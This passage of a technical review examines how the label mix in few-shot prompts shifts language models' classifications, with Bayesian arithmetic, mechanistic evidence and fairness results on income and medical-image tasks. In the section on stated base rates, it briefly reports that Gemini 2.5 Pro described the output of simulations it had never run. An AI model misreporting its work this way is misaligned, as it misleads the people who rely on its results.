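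In a prompt like set B, 75% of the people have high incomes. For a record with a likelihood ratio of 2, a model that follows the prompt's base rate gives "high" odds of 3 × 2 = 6, or a probability of 86%. If the population's rate is 25%, the correction divides these odds by 3 to remove the prompt's base rate and by 3 again to apply the population's. This gives odds of 2/3, or a probability of 40%, as in the table.

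The arithmetic relies on two assumptions. One is that records with a given label have the same mix of features in the prompt as in the population, so that only the label frequencies differ. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes this assumption for language models. The assumption would fail if, for example, a developer chose only clear-cut examples of high earners.

The other assumption is that the model adopted the prompt's base rate, which looks doubtful because models respond very differently to a skewed mix. Suppose the model ignored the mix in set B and worked from 50%, giving 67% for the same record. The full correction would then lower this to 18%, which in log-odds is as far below the right answer of 40% as 67% was above it. A developer therefore needs to know what base rate the model is using, and can't find it by counting the labels in the prompt.

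The correction also doesn't remove errors that the model already makes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the adjustment leaves an error in the log-odds the same size, but can increase or reduce the error in the probability. If a model gives 80% when the right answer is 67%, it is 13 points too high. After adjusting from a base rate of 50% to 25%, the model's answer is 57% and the right answer is 40%. The error is now 17 points, and with a 50% cutoff the decision is wrong.

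### How much a few examples should count

Even when demonstrations are a fair sample of the population, eight of them are poor evidence of its base rate. A Bayesian reasoner who starts out considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, and then sees k positive examples among n, should estimate the rate as

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

For set B, with six positive labels out of eight, this gives 70%. Eight out of eight gives 90%, not 100%.

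Prior knowledge should make the estimate move less. If the reasoner starts with a belief worth α positive and β negative cases, the formula becomes (α + k) / (α + β + n). Someone who has seen 100 skin lesions, 25 of them malignant, should raise the estimate from 25% to 33/108, or about 31%, after seeing eight more, all malignant. A large shift after a few examples is reasonable only for a model that knew little about the base rate beforehand.

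Some of the shifts in earlier experiments are errors on any reading of this formula. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, while the formula puts the base rate of "negative" at 2/6, or 33%. The order of the examples doesn't enter the formula at all, so recency bias has no justification unless the order itself carries information, as it might in a series of cases over time. In Liu's experiment with eight "cat" examples, the base rate justifies odds of nine to one for "cat". A description that fits a dog more than nine times better should overcome them, and "barks, fetches sticks" surely does, yet Qwen3-8B got every dog wrong. (The model may have inferred that the task was to write "cat" whatever the input. That would be a mistake about the task, not about how common cats are.)

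### Tests with coin flips

Coin flips are a convenient test because researchers can calculate the correct probability exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, as well as the Pythia series, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion. They gave each model 50 variants of phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared its probability of "heads" with the correct probability. (A different Gupta led the team that measured robustness to label mixes.)

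Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads, some of them strongly. When the prompt said that X% of flips come up heads, models without instruction tuning mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100. Showing the models a sequence of flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the right values, but they were still not exact after 100. Size didn't help, and the largest Pythia model was mostly further off than the smaller ones.

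Gupta, Corona and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' theorem requires and go wrong mainly because they start from poor priors. But the departure from Bayes' theorem is substantial. To match the models' behavior, the researchers had to give older flips less weight. Their formula keeps running counts of heads and tails, multiplies both by a factor γ at each flip, and then adds one to the count for the latest result. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian update. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

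The total weight of all past flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Llama-3.1-8B, with γ = 0.88, was in effect using about eight flips, and its instruction-tuned version, with γ = 0.47, fewer than two. Some forgetting made sense in this test because the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through the 100 flips, but the same forgetting is recency bias when demonstrations are in an arbitrary order. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning generally makes models forget faster, but they compared only three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and the instruction-tuned Mistral forgot more slowly than its base model.

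Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran a similar test on seven larger instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 3 family and four from Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose true rate of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%, with one flip per turn of a conversation. After each flip, the researchers asked the model to predict the next one and compared its probability of heads with the right answer, (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, that is 16/22, or 73%.

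The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models frequently moved towards 0% or 100% when the evidence didn't warrant it. The prompt format accounted for part of the deviation, since the smaller models could behave quite differently when all the flips came in a single prompt.

The question the models were asked may also partly explain the larger models' overconfidence. The best prediction for a coin that lands on heads 73% of the time is always "heads", so a model could put nearly all its probability on that option without misjudging the coin. But if a model carried such an exaggerated rate into a classification task, the effect would be large. With a base rate of 75% for "high", a record has to fit "low" more than three times better than "high" to change the answer, and with a base rate of 95% it has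 to fit more than 19 times better.

A coin flip has no input to weigh against the base rate, so these tests cover only half of the benchmark. Another *BayesBench* task covers more of it. The model had to use a person's film ratings to work out which of four types of viewer they were, and then predict their rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but Samanta and colleagues found that this didn't reliably produce well-calibrated predictions.

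### Base rates stated in words

Developers can also write the base rate in the prompt. People often make poor use of such information. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked participants to judge whether a person was an engineer or a lawyer, given a short description of the person and the number of each in the group. They reported that participants relied on how well the description matched the stereotype and largely ignored the numbers. This is called base-rate neglect, and *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 shows it about as often as people do.

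Li and Rui (2024) adapted the experiment in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They told the model about a group of 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 worked in computer science and the rest in the humanities, and described Jason, a randomly chosen member of the group. The prior odds that Jason works in computer science are 3 in the first version and 1/3 in the second, so the posterior odds should be nine times as high in the first version for any given description. With this design, the researchers don't need to know how informative the description is.

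| Description of Jason | GPT-4o's probability at 75% / 25% | Ratio of odds, GPT-4o | Ratio of odds, all six models | Ratio of odds, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 75% / 25% | 9 | 3 to 9 | 2.25 |
| Typical computer scientist | 78% / 74% | 1.25 | 1.18 to 2.58 | 2.02 |
| Typical humanities scholar | 24% / 24% | 1.04 | 1 to 1.60 | 1.99 |

The human figures come from older studies with groups of 70 and 30, where the correct ratio is about 5.4. Most of the models used the base rate perfectly when the description was uninformative but almost ignored it when the description fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o gave 74% at the lower base rate, so it should have given 96% at the higher one. Small changes of wording could stop models from neglecting the base rate. For instance, when Li and Rui replaced "probability" with "posterior probability", models could switch to calculating the answer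 step by step.

Models can overreact to a base rate as well as neglect it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion weights whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and added a sentence giving the share of AI texts as 20% or 80%. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. In the base models, the average factor was only 1.2 to 4.1. After post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six overreacted, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still underreacted.

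The size of the overreaction depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it was far smaller when the sentence gave the share of human texts first. The post-trained models' odds also responded more strongly to both the texts and the base rate, so comparing the raw factors overstates the increase in the base rate's weight. Relative to how much the models' odds varied between texts, the base rate's influence still rose in five of the six models, at least with the original wording.

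Models that reason before answering can do much better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told the model the base rate of each class, how each experiment's results depended on the class, and what the results were. All five models they tested without reasoning gave probabilities far from the correct ones. Three of them also had a reasoning mode, and with it on they came close to the exact answer, with occasional arithmetic errors. In a version too complex for exact calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again came close.

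This success doesn't carry over directly to few-shot classification. Filbry and colleagues supplied all the numbers, but a prompt with eight income records contains neither the base rate nor the likelihood ratio. The model has to estimate both, and developers often take its answer straight from the next-word probabilities, without having it reason first.

A model can decide differently when it is given a rate as a number than when it sees a series of cases. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles, with the odds given either as percentages or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 chose similarly in both formats and mostly picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose quite differently when they saw past payoffs, and their choices were further from the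 best policy. Choosing a gamble differs from classifying a record, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will treat "25% are high" and two "high" examples out of eight as equivalent.

The hardest case is a conflict, such as a prompt that states a base rate of 25% and then shows six positive examples out of eight. If the stated rate is reliable, the model should use it and ignore the proportion in the examples, though the examples can still help it learn what each label looks like. None of these studies tests that situation. Gupta, Corona and colleagues say that examples outweigh stated biases, but they mainly compared the effect of a statement in some prompts with the effect of flips in others. The nearest evidence on conflict concerns instructions in general. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports Camassa and Shiller's finding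 that models can stop following an instruction after repeated demonstrations that contradict it, and follow the pattern instead. Examples might override a stated base rate in the same way.

### Sampled or picked?

All of these calculations treat the demonstrations as a random sample. If they are one, their mix is evidence about the population, and a model should use it. But if someone picked them to illustrate the task, their mix reflects that person's choices and may not be evidence about the population at all.

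Suppose the true base rate of positive labels is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Six positive labels in a random sample of eight are 81 times as probable if the rate is 75%, so confidence in that rate should rise to about 99%. But if the developer would have chosen six positive examples in either case, the same prompt is equally probable under both rates, and confidence should stay at 50%. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, likewise stress that random sampling of the descriptions is crucial to treating the engineer and lawyer experiment as a problem of revising probabilities.

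People probably don't pick representative examples. In an experiment with a game played on colored tiles, *Showing versus Doing* (2026) compared participants who were demonstrating the game with others who were only playing it. The demonstrators visited a wider variety of tiles and retraced their steps more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) formally models a teacher who favors short sets of examples from which a learner is likely to recover the right rule. The number of examples this teacher gives for a label depends on how hard the label is to learn, not how common it is. Saerens and colleagues give the case-control study in medical research as an example of data with the wrong base rates. Researchers recruit patients with a disease and a comparison group without it, often in similar numbers, however rare the disease is.

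A perfectly even set is a sign that someone chose the examples deliberately. Even when the true base rate is 50%, a random sample of eight has exactly four of each label only 27% of the time, and its labels strictly alternate less than 1% of the time. A careful reasoner would therefore disregard the mix and rely on what it already knew about the population.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models draw conclusions from samples without considering how the samples were produced, though it supports this with hypothetical cases rather than measurements. Most prompts would give the model little information about how the examples were chosen anyway, since they introduce them with a phrase like "Here are some examples" or with nothing.

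The same shift can therefore be a sensible inference from the examples and still lead to wrong judgments about people. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of malignant examples, the share among the test patients stayed at about a quarter, so the additional "malignant" answers were bound to include many false alarms. But nothing in the labels indicated that the researchers had chosen the mix on purpose. A developer can supply this information by writing that the examples are illustrations and that about 25% of real cases are positive. It is unclear whether models would then discount the examples by the right amount, and Laubrock's results suggest that some assistants would overreact to the stated figure.

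## What inside the model makes it follow the mix?

A shift towards the majority label must come from the same computation that processes the examples, because a language model has no separate step that counts labels. Some researchers trace how the model copies labels from the examples to its answer. Others describe how its label probabilities change overall, or how it combines the examples with what it learned in training. Still others study features that just happen to occur with a label in the examples.

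### Copying labels from the examples

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers, each containing attention heads. At any position in the text, a head gives a weight to every position up to that point and copies in a mixture of the information stored there, in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to one, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it.

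In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) looked for the attention heads that matter in few-shot classification. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J sentences from five datasets, with two demonstrations of each label. The labels were "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the demonstrations. In each model, the researchers found 12 important heads, six that mainly supported "foo" and six that mainly supported "bar". Disabling these heads cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When the researchers disabled only the "foo" heads in Llama, it got almost every "foo" case wrong and 99.2% of the "bar" cases right.

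The researchers propose that the model works in three steps. Early layers gather information about each example at the position of its label. In later layers, the important heads compare the new input with what is stored at each label position and give more weight to closer matches. The heads then copy the labels to the end of the prompt in proportion to those weights. When the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, the weights moved as this account predicts. The "bar" heads, for instance, gave 91% more weight to "bar" positions in Llama and 86% more in GPT-J.

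A majority label has an advantage because the heads can copy it from more examples. Suppose the new record resembles the "low" examples, and a head gives three units of weight to each of them and one unit to each "high" example. With four examples of each label, "low" receives 12 of the 16 units, or 75%. With six "high" examples and two "low" ones, each label receives six units. With seven "high" examples and one "low" one, "low" receives only three of the ten units, even though the head still gives the "low" example three times the weight of any other.

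To test this, Yu and Ananiadou removed the last "foo" demonstration from each prompt. In both models, the total weight on "foo" positions fell and the weight on "bar" positions rose. This is weak evidence, because the weights sum to one and would probably have moved that way anyway. The removed demonstration was also the closest to the new input, so the test doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of recency.

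In a more informative test, they started with two to four demonstrations of each label, removed one demonstration, and then amplified the information that the important heads copied from the rarer label. The boost was 0.03 times the ratio of the larger label count to the smaller. This reduced the change in accuracy caused by the imbalance by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J. It helped in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but for GPT-J on financial news the change grew from 0.04 to 0.06. A shortage of copied information therefore seems to explain part of majority label bias. Most of the effect remained, either because the boost was too weak or because other parts of the model contribute.

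*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the process in more detail in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers record the class of each example at its label, and about 90 heads in the upper layers copy the labels of matching examples. No single head was essential, but removing 20 of the copying heads roughly halved the odds of the correct label, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

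They also found about two dozen heads that push against whichever label came last. Without these heads, the odds of the correct label were about four times as high on average, but the model favored the most recent label. Recency bias may therefore depend on how well these heads offset the copying heads' preference for later examples, which could help explain why its strength varies between models.

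Gao and Gao's evidence on majority labels is less direct, because their prompts had equal numbers of examples for each label. Attention to matching examples rose with their number, but not in proportion. One head put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Being rare may weaken a label's influence, but the model could still correctly retrieve a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated.

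### A shift in the label marginal

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* describes the model's output rather than its internal parts. It divides what the model has learned from a prompt into p(x | y), what inputs with a given label look like, and the label marginal p(y), how common each label is overall. The paper argues that a few examples usually leave p(x | y) roughly right but distort p(y).

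Changing the base rate p(y) multiplies every input's odds by the same number, so it can't change how the inputs rank. If the paper is right, different prompts should produce very different decisions but similar rankings.

The researchers tested this on film reviews from SST-2, using GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and four demonstrations with various label mixes and orders. They measured the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average AUROC was typically above 0.95 and changed little between prompts. F1, which depends on the model's decisions, barely reached 0.8 on average and varied widely.

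They then estimated p(y) by having the model continue each prompt with 100 new reviews, classifying those reviews with the same prompt, and averaging the label probabilities. The estimate shifted towards the majority label but also leaned towards "positive" overall. The estimated probability of "positive" was above 0.5 unless all four demonstrations were negative.

The stable ranking is better evidence than the higher average. A prompt full of positive reviews may cause the model to write more positive reviews, which would raise the average even if the prompt didn't change how the model classified any particular review. But AUROC ignores the size of the scores. Cubing every input's odds would leave it unchanged, so a stable AUROC doesn't prove that every input's log-odds moved by the same amount. Film reviews are also easy to rank, and a skewed prompt might disrupt the ranking more on a harder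 task.

Liu's experiments with eight identical labels are a stricter test. If such a prompt changed only the label marginal, a suitable correction should restore accuracy. Contextual calibration removed the bias on an arithmetic task but left a gap of 40 percentage points when the model was telling dogs from cats. The method may have used the wrong correction, because it estimates the shift from an empty input such as "N/A". The prompt may also have damaged the ranking itself.

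Liu also looked at which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favored. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" was ahead of "cat" for nearly every dog, even though all the demonstrations had the label "cat". By layer 14, it was ahead for none. Attention appears to carry the skew here as well. In a similar model, Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a balanced prompt. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for the balanced prompt itself.

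Liu argues that this pattern contradicts Bayesian explanations, since a Bayesian calculation would not find the right answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian model could show much the same pattern in its middle layers if it first worked out how well a description fits each label and brought in the label frequencies later. The size of the shift is a better objection, because eight "cat" labels don't justify ignoring such clear descriptions.

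The prompt also affects which labels the model is likely to produce. When Liu labeled the examples with five different nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In a task with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the examples reduced its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with a balanced prompt.

### Pretrained knowledge against the prompt

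How far a prompt moves a model should also depend on what the model already knows. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a simple case with two labels. The inputs for each label are points scattered around a center, and the two clouds of points overlap. The model has learned from its training roughly where such centers lie, and it combines this knowledge with the examples by Bayes' theorem. It then answers "positive" when

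N(x) > (n₋ + 1) / (n₊ + 1)

Here N(x) is how many times better the input fits the positive cloud than the negative one, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative demonstrations. The right-hand side is the same Bayesian threshold as before, with the base rate estimated from the label counts.

The mix also affects N(x), because the model has to estimate the centers. Its estimate for the positive label is

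center₊ = (σ²θ + τ² × sum of the positive examples) / (σ² + n₊τ²)

where θ is the center expected from training, σ² is the spread of inputs around a center, and τ² is how much the centers varied in training. The fewer examples a label has, the closer its estimated center stays to θ. If the training misleads the model about a task, a rare label has fewer examples to correct the mistake.

He and colleagues prove that as the share of positive examples in the prompt approaches zero, accuracy on positive cases does too, even if the prompt is long enough to contain many positive examples. As in the earlier example of the managers, a model that misses nearly all positive cases can still make the fewest errors possible if the population has the same mix as the prompt.

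The predicted pattern also appeared in real language models. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B 50 demonstrations from SST-2 and raised the share of positive ones from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. As the share rose, the models became more accurate on positive reviews and less accurate on negative ones.

Transformers can also learn to go against the majority. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences in which exactly half the labels were positive. When they then gave it only positive labels, it firmly predicted "negative", which would bring the sequence closer to an even split. They call this mean reversion. Whether a model follows the majority or compensates for it therefore depends on the sequences it was trained on.

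The theory also predicts when examples should override what the model learned in training. If the two conflict, the model should still rely on its training when kτ² is much smaller than σ², where k is the number of examples, and follow the examples when kτ² is much larger. In a simulation with τ² = σ², a small transformer whose training contradicted the examples reached about 87% accuracy after 20 examples.

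*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered language models' performance by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. The paper tested six models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The models apparently knew how to do many of the tasks already and needed the demonstrations mainly to show the format, the possible labels and the kind of input to expect.

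Min and colleagues drew their random labels with equal probability, so the mix was not consistently skewed toward any label. When they drew the labels in the proportions found in the real data, performance dropped even less. This suggests that label frequencies can matter even when it makes little difference which input has which label.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a possible reason. It found that some attention heads focus mainly on the labels in the demonstrations and help the model recognize the label set, while others focus on the new input and help determine which label fits. The first kind can still help the model recognize the label set when the labels are random.

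Consistently reversed labels are harder to ignore. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights demonstrations with every label reversed, so that positive reviews, for example, were labeled negative and vice versa. The paper concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero, but it would be zero for any model because it counts only predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

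In the paper's other results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly without demonstrations and 47.4% after eight with reversed labels. The other 52.6% of its answers followed the reversed labels. With one reversed demonstration, accuracy on sentiment tasks fell by only 5 to 10 points. The model therefore followed the examples more as their number grew, as the theory of He and colleagues predicts, but eight were not enough to make it follow them consistently.

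Gao and Gao measured this balance in four sizes of the Qwen3 base model. They used 12 demonstrations with labels such as "animal" and "food", first with their normal meanings and then swapped. The table gives the average log-odds of the answer that follows the demonstrations in each case. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference is the effect of the words' meanings.

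| Model size | Normal labels | Exchanged labels | Due to demonstrations | Due to word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences almost exactly cancel when the labels are swapped. Both are stronger in larger models, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. Turning the 4B base model into an assistant made both about 2.5 times as strong and left their ratio nearly the same. These tests concern the meaning of the labels rather than their frequency, but they suggest that results with "foo" and "bar", including Yu and Ananiadou's, may not carry over fully to labels such as "high income", which a model has already learned a lot about.

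### Features that happen to go with a label

Examples can also mislead a model through a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the examples but not necessarily elsewhere. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, training a transformer from scratch to classify images from examples. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training sequences, 90% of landbirds appeared against land and 90% of waterbirds against water.

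The standard way to train such a model is to draw the examples and the new image from the same data. The background is then as useful for the new image as for the examples. A model that uses only the background is right 90% of the time, and the training does nothing to discourage this shortcut.

At first, the model ignored the examples because the task never changed and it could memorize how to tell the birds apart. The researchers prevented this by shuffling the numbers that represented each image, in a different way for each sequence. The model then had to use the examples, but its accuracy was still about five points lower on the worst combination of bird and background than on the usual ones.

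To discourage the shortcut, the researchers kept the correlation in the examples but drew the new images equally from all four combinations of bird and background. This worked on Waterbirds, but the model had learned to ignore only that background signal. When they made the background much more conspicuous, the model got every image with a matching background right and every other image wrong. Training on many artificial tasks with different spurious features helped on new tasks, including the original Waterbirds, but the model still failed on the conspicuous version.

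Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same weaknesses with pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. Their models were still specially trained, not general language models. For general language models, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Schoch and Ji's finding that models can learn to associate labels with input length. A developer could easily create such a pattern by accident, for example by choosing long complaints and short compliments as examples.

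Spurious associations can also come from a model's earlier training. In *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the input and the outcome. For instance, family wealth might affect both a person's education and their income. They prove that pretraining a transformer on confounded data biases the predictions it later makes from examples, and that this bias is proportional to the strength of the confounding.

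The proof in the submitted version of *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* is for a single-layer transformer that uses simplified attention and predicts numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how large the bias would be in a language model. Biases from different features can also cancel. The proposed remedy uses a few unconfounded examples twice, first with their real outcomes and then with the model's errors on them.

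### Which explanations are compatible?

Copying through attention and a shift in the label marginal may be two descriptions of the same process. In the example with three units of weight for a match, the odds of "low" are 3 × (number of "low" examples / number of "high" examples). The first factor depends on the record and the second only on the mix, as in Bayes' theorem. Real heads add to a label's score instead of setting its probability, so the correspondence with Bayes' theorem won't be exact. But a model could behave as if it had estimated a base rate without calculating one. He and colleagues' theory is also compatible with copying, because it describes what the model should answer, not which parts of the model produce the answer.

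A shift in the label marginal can't explain the effect of a spurious feature. In set D, the labels are balanced overall, but most of the men are labeled "high" and most of the women "low". If such a prompt raises the probability of "high" for men and lowers it for women, it can change how men and women rank against each other. A correction that treats everyone alike can't undo that change in ranking.

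Copying through attention could produce such a change. If the heads match records partly by sex, they will give more weight to the examples of women when the record is a woman's, and most of those examples are labeled "low". Gao and Gao provide some evidence against this. When they replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length, the log-odds moved by only 0.08 on average, so the heads seemed to respond to little besides the class. But they did not design those prompts to contain a second feature that correlated with the labels, as sex does in set D.

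## Do models learn different outcome rates for different groups?

Models can learn different outcome rates for different groups, at least when the difference in the prompt is large and the group is easy to recognize. Researchers have tested this by varying the gap in outcome rates between groups in the examples while keeping the number of examples fixed. With income records, the effect was clear only at the largest gap. With photographs of skin, predictions for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients came to differ by up to 30 percentage points.

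### Income records

Wang and colleagues ran the first controlled test, on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained 32 records from the Adult dataset, the most the models could fit. Each record described a person in words, listing 14 attributes, including sex. Across prompts, the proportion of men with high incomes minus the proportion of women with high incomes was 0, 0.5 or 1. The models then predicted whether 200 other people had high incomes. Men and women in this test group had high incomes at the same rate, so a model that classified everyone correctly would show no disparity.

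| Model | Gap in the prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 61.5% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 69.5% | 0.026 | 0.062 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 72.0% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 78.5% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79.0% | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that 32 skewed examples can make predictions unfair very effectively. Their figures support this only when the gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes in the prompt is 1, meaning that every man has a high income and every woman a low one. At a gap of 0.5, the unfairness of the predictions barely changed.

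The test is too small to show that there is really a threshold, though. Suppose the 200 people were 100 men and 100 women, and the model answered "high" about half the time. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The demographic parity difference ignores which group is favored, so chance differences don't average out to zero. A model with no real disparity would score about 0.06 on average, which is more than GPT-3.5 scored with either of the first two prompts. GPT-4's 0.28 is four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-3.5's 0.12 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. A true rise of 0.05 between the first two prompts could easily have gone unnoticed in either model.

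Bayes' theorem also predicts roughly this late rise. Suppose the prompt has 16 men and 16 women, and the model estimates a separate base rate for each sex with the earlier formula, (1 + k) / (2 + n). At a gap of 0.5, where 12 of the men and 4 of the women are high earners, the estimates are 72% and 28%. A man's odds of a high income are then 6.8 times those of a woman with an otherwise identical record. At a gap of 1, the estimates are 94% and 6%, and the factor is 289. But a factor of 6.8 should already change many borderline decisions, so the models seem to have responded less than this calculation justifies. They may have relied on what they had learned about incomes in training, or on the other 13 attributes.

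Accuracy rose as the prompts became more skewed, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4. Sex did not predict income in the test set, so the skew itself can't have helped. Changing the skew meant changing the people in the prompt, and some sets of people may have been better examples. That also makes it harder to attribute the whole change in disparity to the skew. With no demonstrations, the disparity on an evenly matched test set was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. Even with the most skewed prompt, GPT-3.5's disparity stayed below 0.17.

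In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) reused the design with ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and prompts of 16 and 32 examples. They mainly wanted to choose good examples, so they scored each candidate by how much accuracy changed, on average, when they added it to prompts of various lengths and orders. The examples in their prompts were therefore not random, unlike those in most few-shot experiments.

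With 16 examples, the demographic parity difference for their two selection methods averaged 0.03 with no gap, 0.12 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.13 at a gap of 1, so most of the rise came before the gap reached 0.5. With 32 examples, the averages were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.13, which is closer to the late rise that Wang and colleagues found.

The low starting point at 16 examples is doubtful, however. If both groups in the test set have the same base rate π, then

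difference in positive rates = π × (difference in true positive rates) + (1 − π) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the test set has no gap, the demographic parity difference can't exceed the equalized odds difference, because a weighted average can't be larger than the larger of its two parts. All six of Wang and colleagues' results are within this limit. Xie and colleagues also tried three older selection methods. With 16 examples and no gap in the prompt, four of their five results exceed the limit, including one with a demographic parity difference of 0.068 and an equalized odds difference of 0.036. Either the test set had a gap or some of the figures are wrong. In both studies, a complete gap in the prompt tends to increase the disparity, but we can't tell from them how much a moderate gap matters.

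### Skin tone and sex in medical images

Xu and colleagues tested for group majority label bias with the same three commercial models and two diagnostic tasks as before. They kept the number of demonstrations constant and increased the difference in positive rates between the two groups (light-skinned and dark-skinned patients in one task, men and women in the other). The two groups' positive rates stayed equal in the test images.

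For most combinations of model and task, predictions for the two groups differed more as the gap between the groups' outcome rates in the prompt grew. On skin lesions, the largest difference between the groups in the rate of "malignant" answers was about 30 percentage points for each model. On chest X-rays, the largest difference was closer to 10 points.

With about 50 test images in each group, the standard error of such a difference is up to 10 percentage points. A 30-point difference is well beyond that. The 10-point difference corresponds to about five patients and is the largest of several, so chance could account for much of it. The trend is somewhat more reliable than any single figure, because Xu and colleagues again ran each condition three times on the same test images.

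Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect is three times as large on skin photographs because a model can apply a group's base rate only as far as it can tell who belongs to the group. To check this, they asked the models to identify each patient's group. All three models classified skin tone very accurately without any examples. The models were poor at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray, so Xu and colleagues gave them up to 50 examples and took each model's best result. Even then, accuracy was above chance but generally much lower than for skin tone.

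A simple calculation shows how strongly detection could matter. Suppose a model identifies each person's group correctly with probability a, both in the demonstrations and in the test cases, and the groups are equally large. Random mistakes among the demonstrations mix the groups together, so the apparent gap shrinks to (2a − 1) times the real one. Mistakes among the test cases then dilute it by the same factor again. If predictions move in proportion to the apparent gap, the result is

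effect = (2a − 1)² × effect with perfect detection

At 90% accuracy, 64% of the effect remains, compared with 25% at 75% accuracy and 4% at 60%. A model that always recognized skin tone and recognized sex 79% of the time would show the observed ratio of three to one.

The hypothesis is plausible, but two tasks are weak evidence for it. The tasks also differ in their base rates and probably in how many cases are borderline, and either difference could change the size of the effect. Writing the patient's sex next to each X-ray would be a more direct test. If the effect is limited by the model's difficulty in detecting sex from the image, the gap in predictions should grow.

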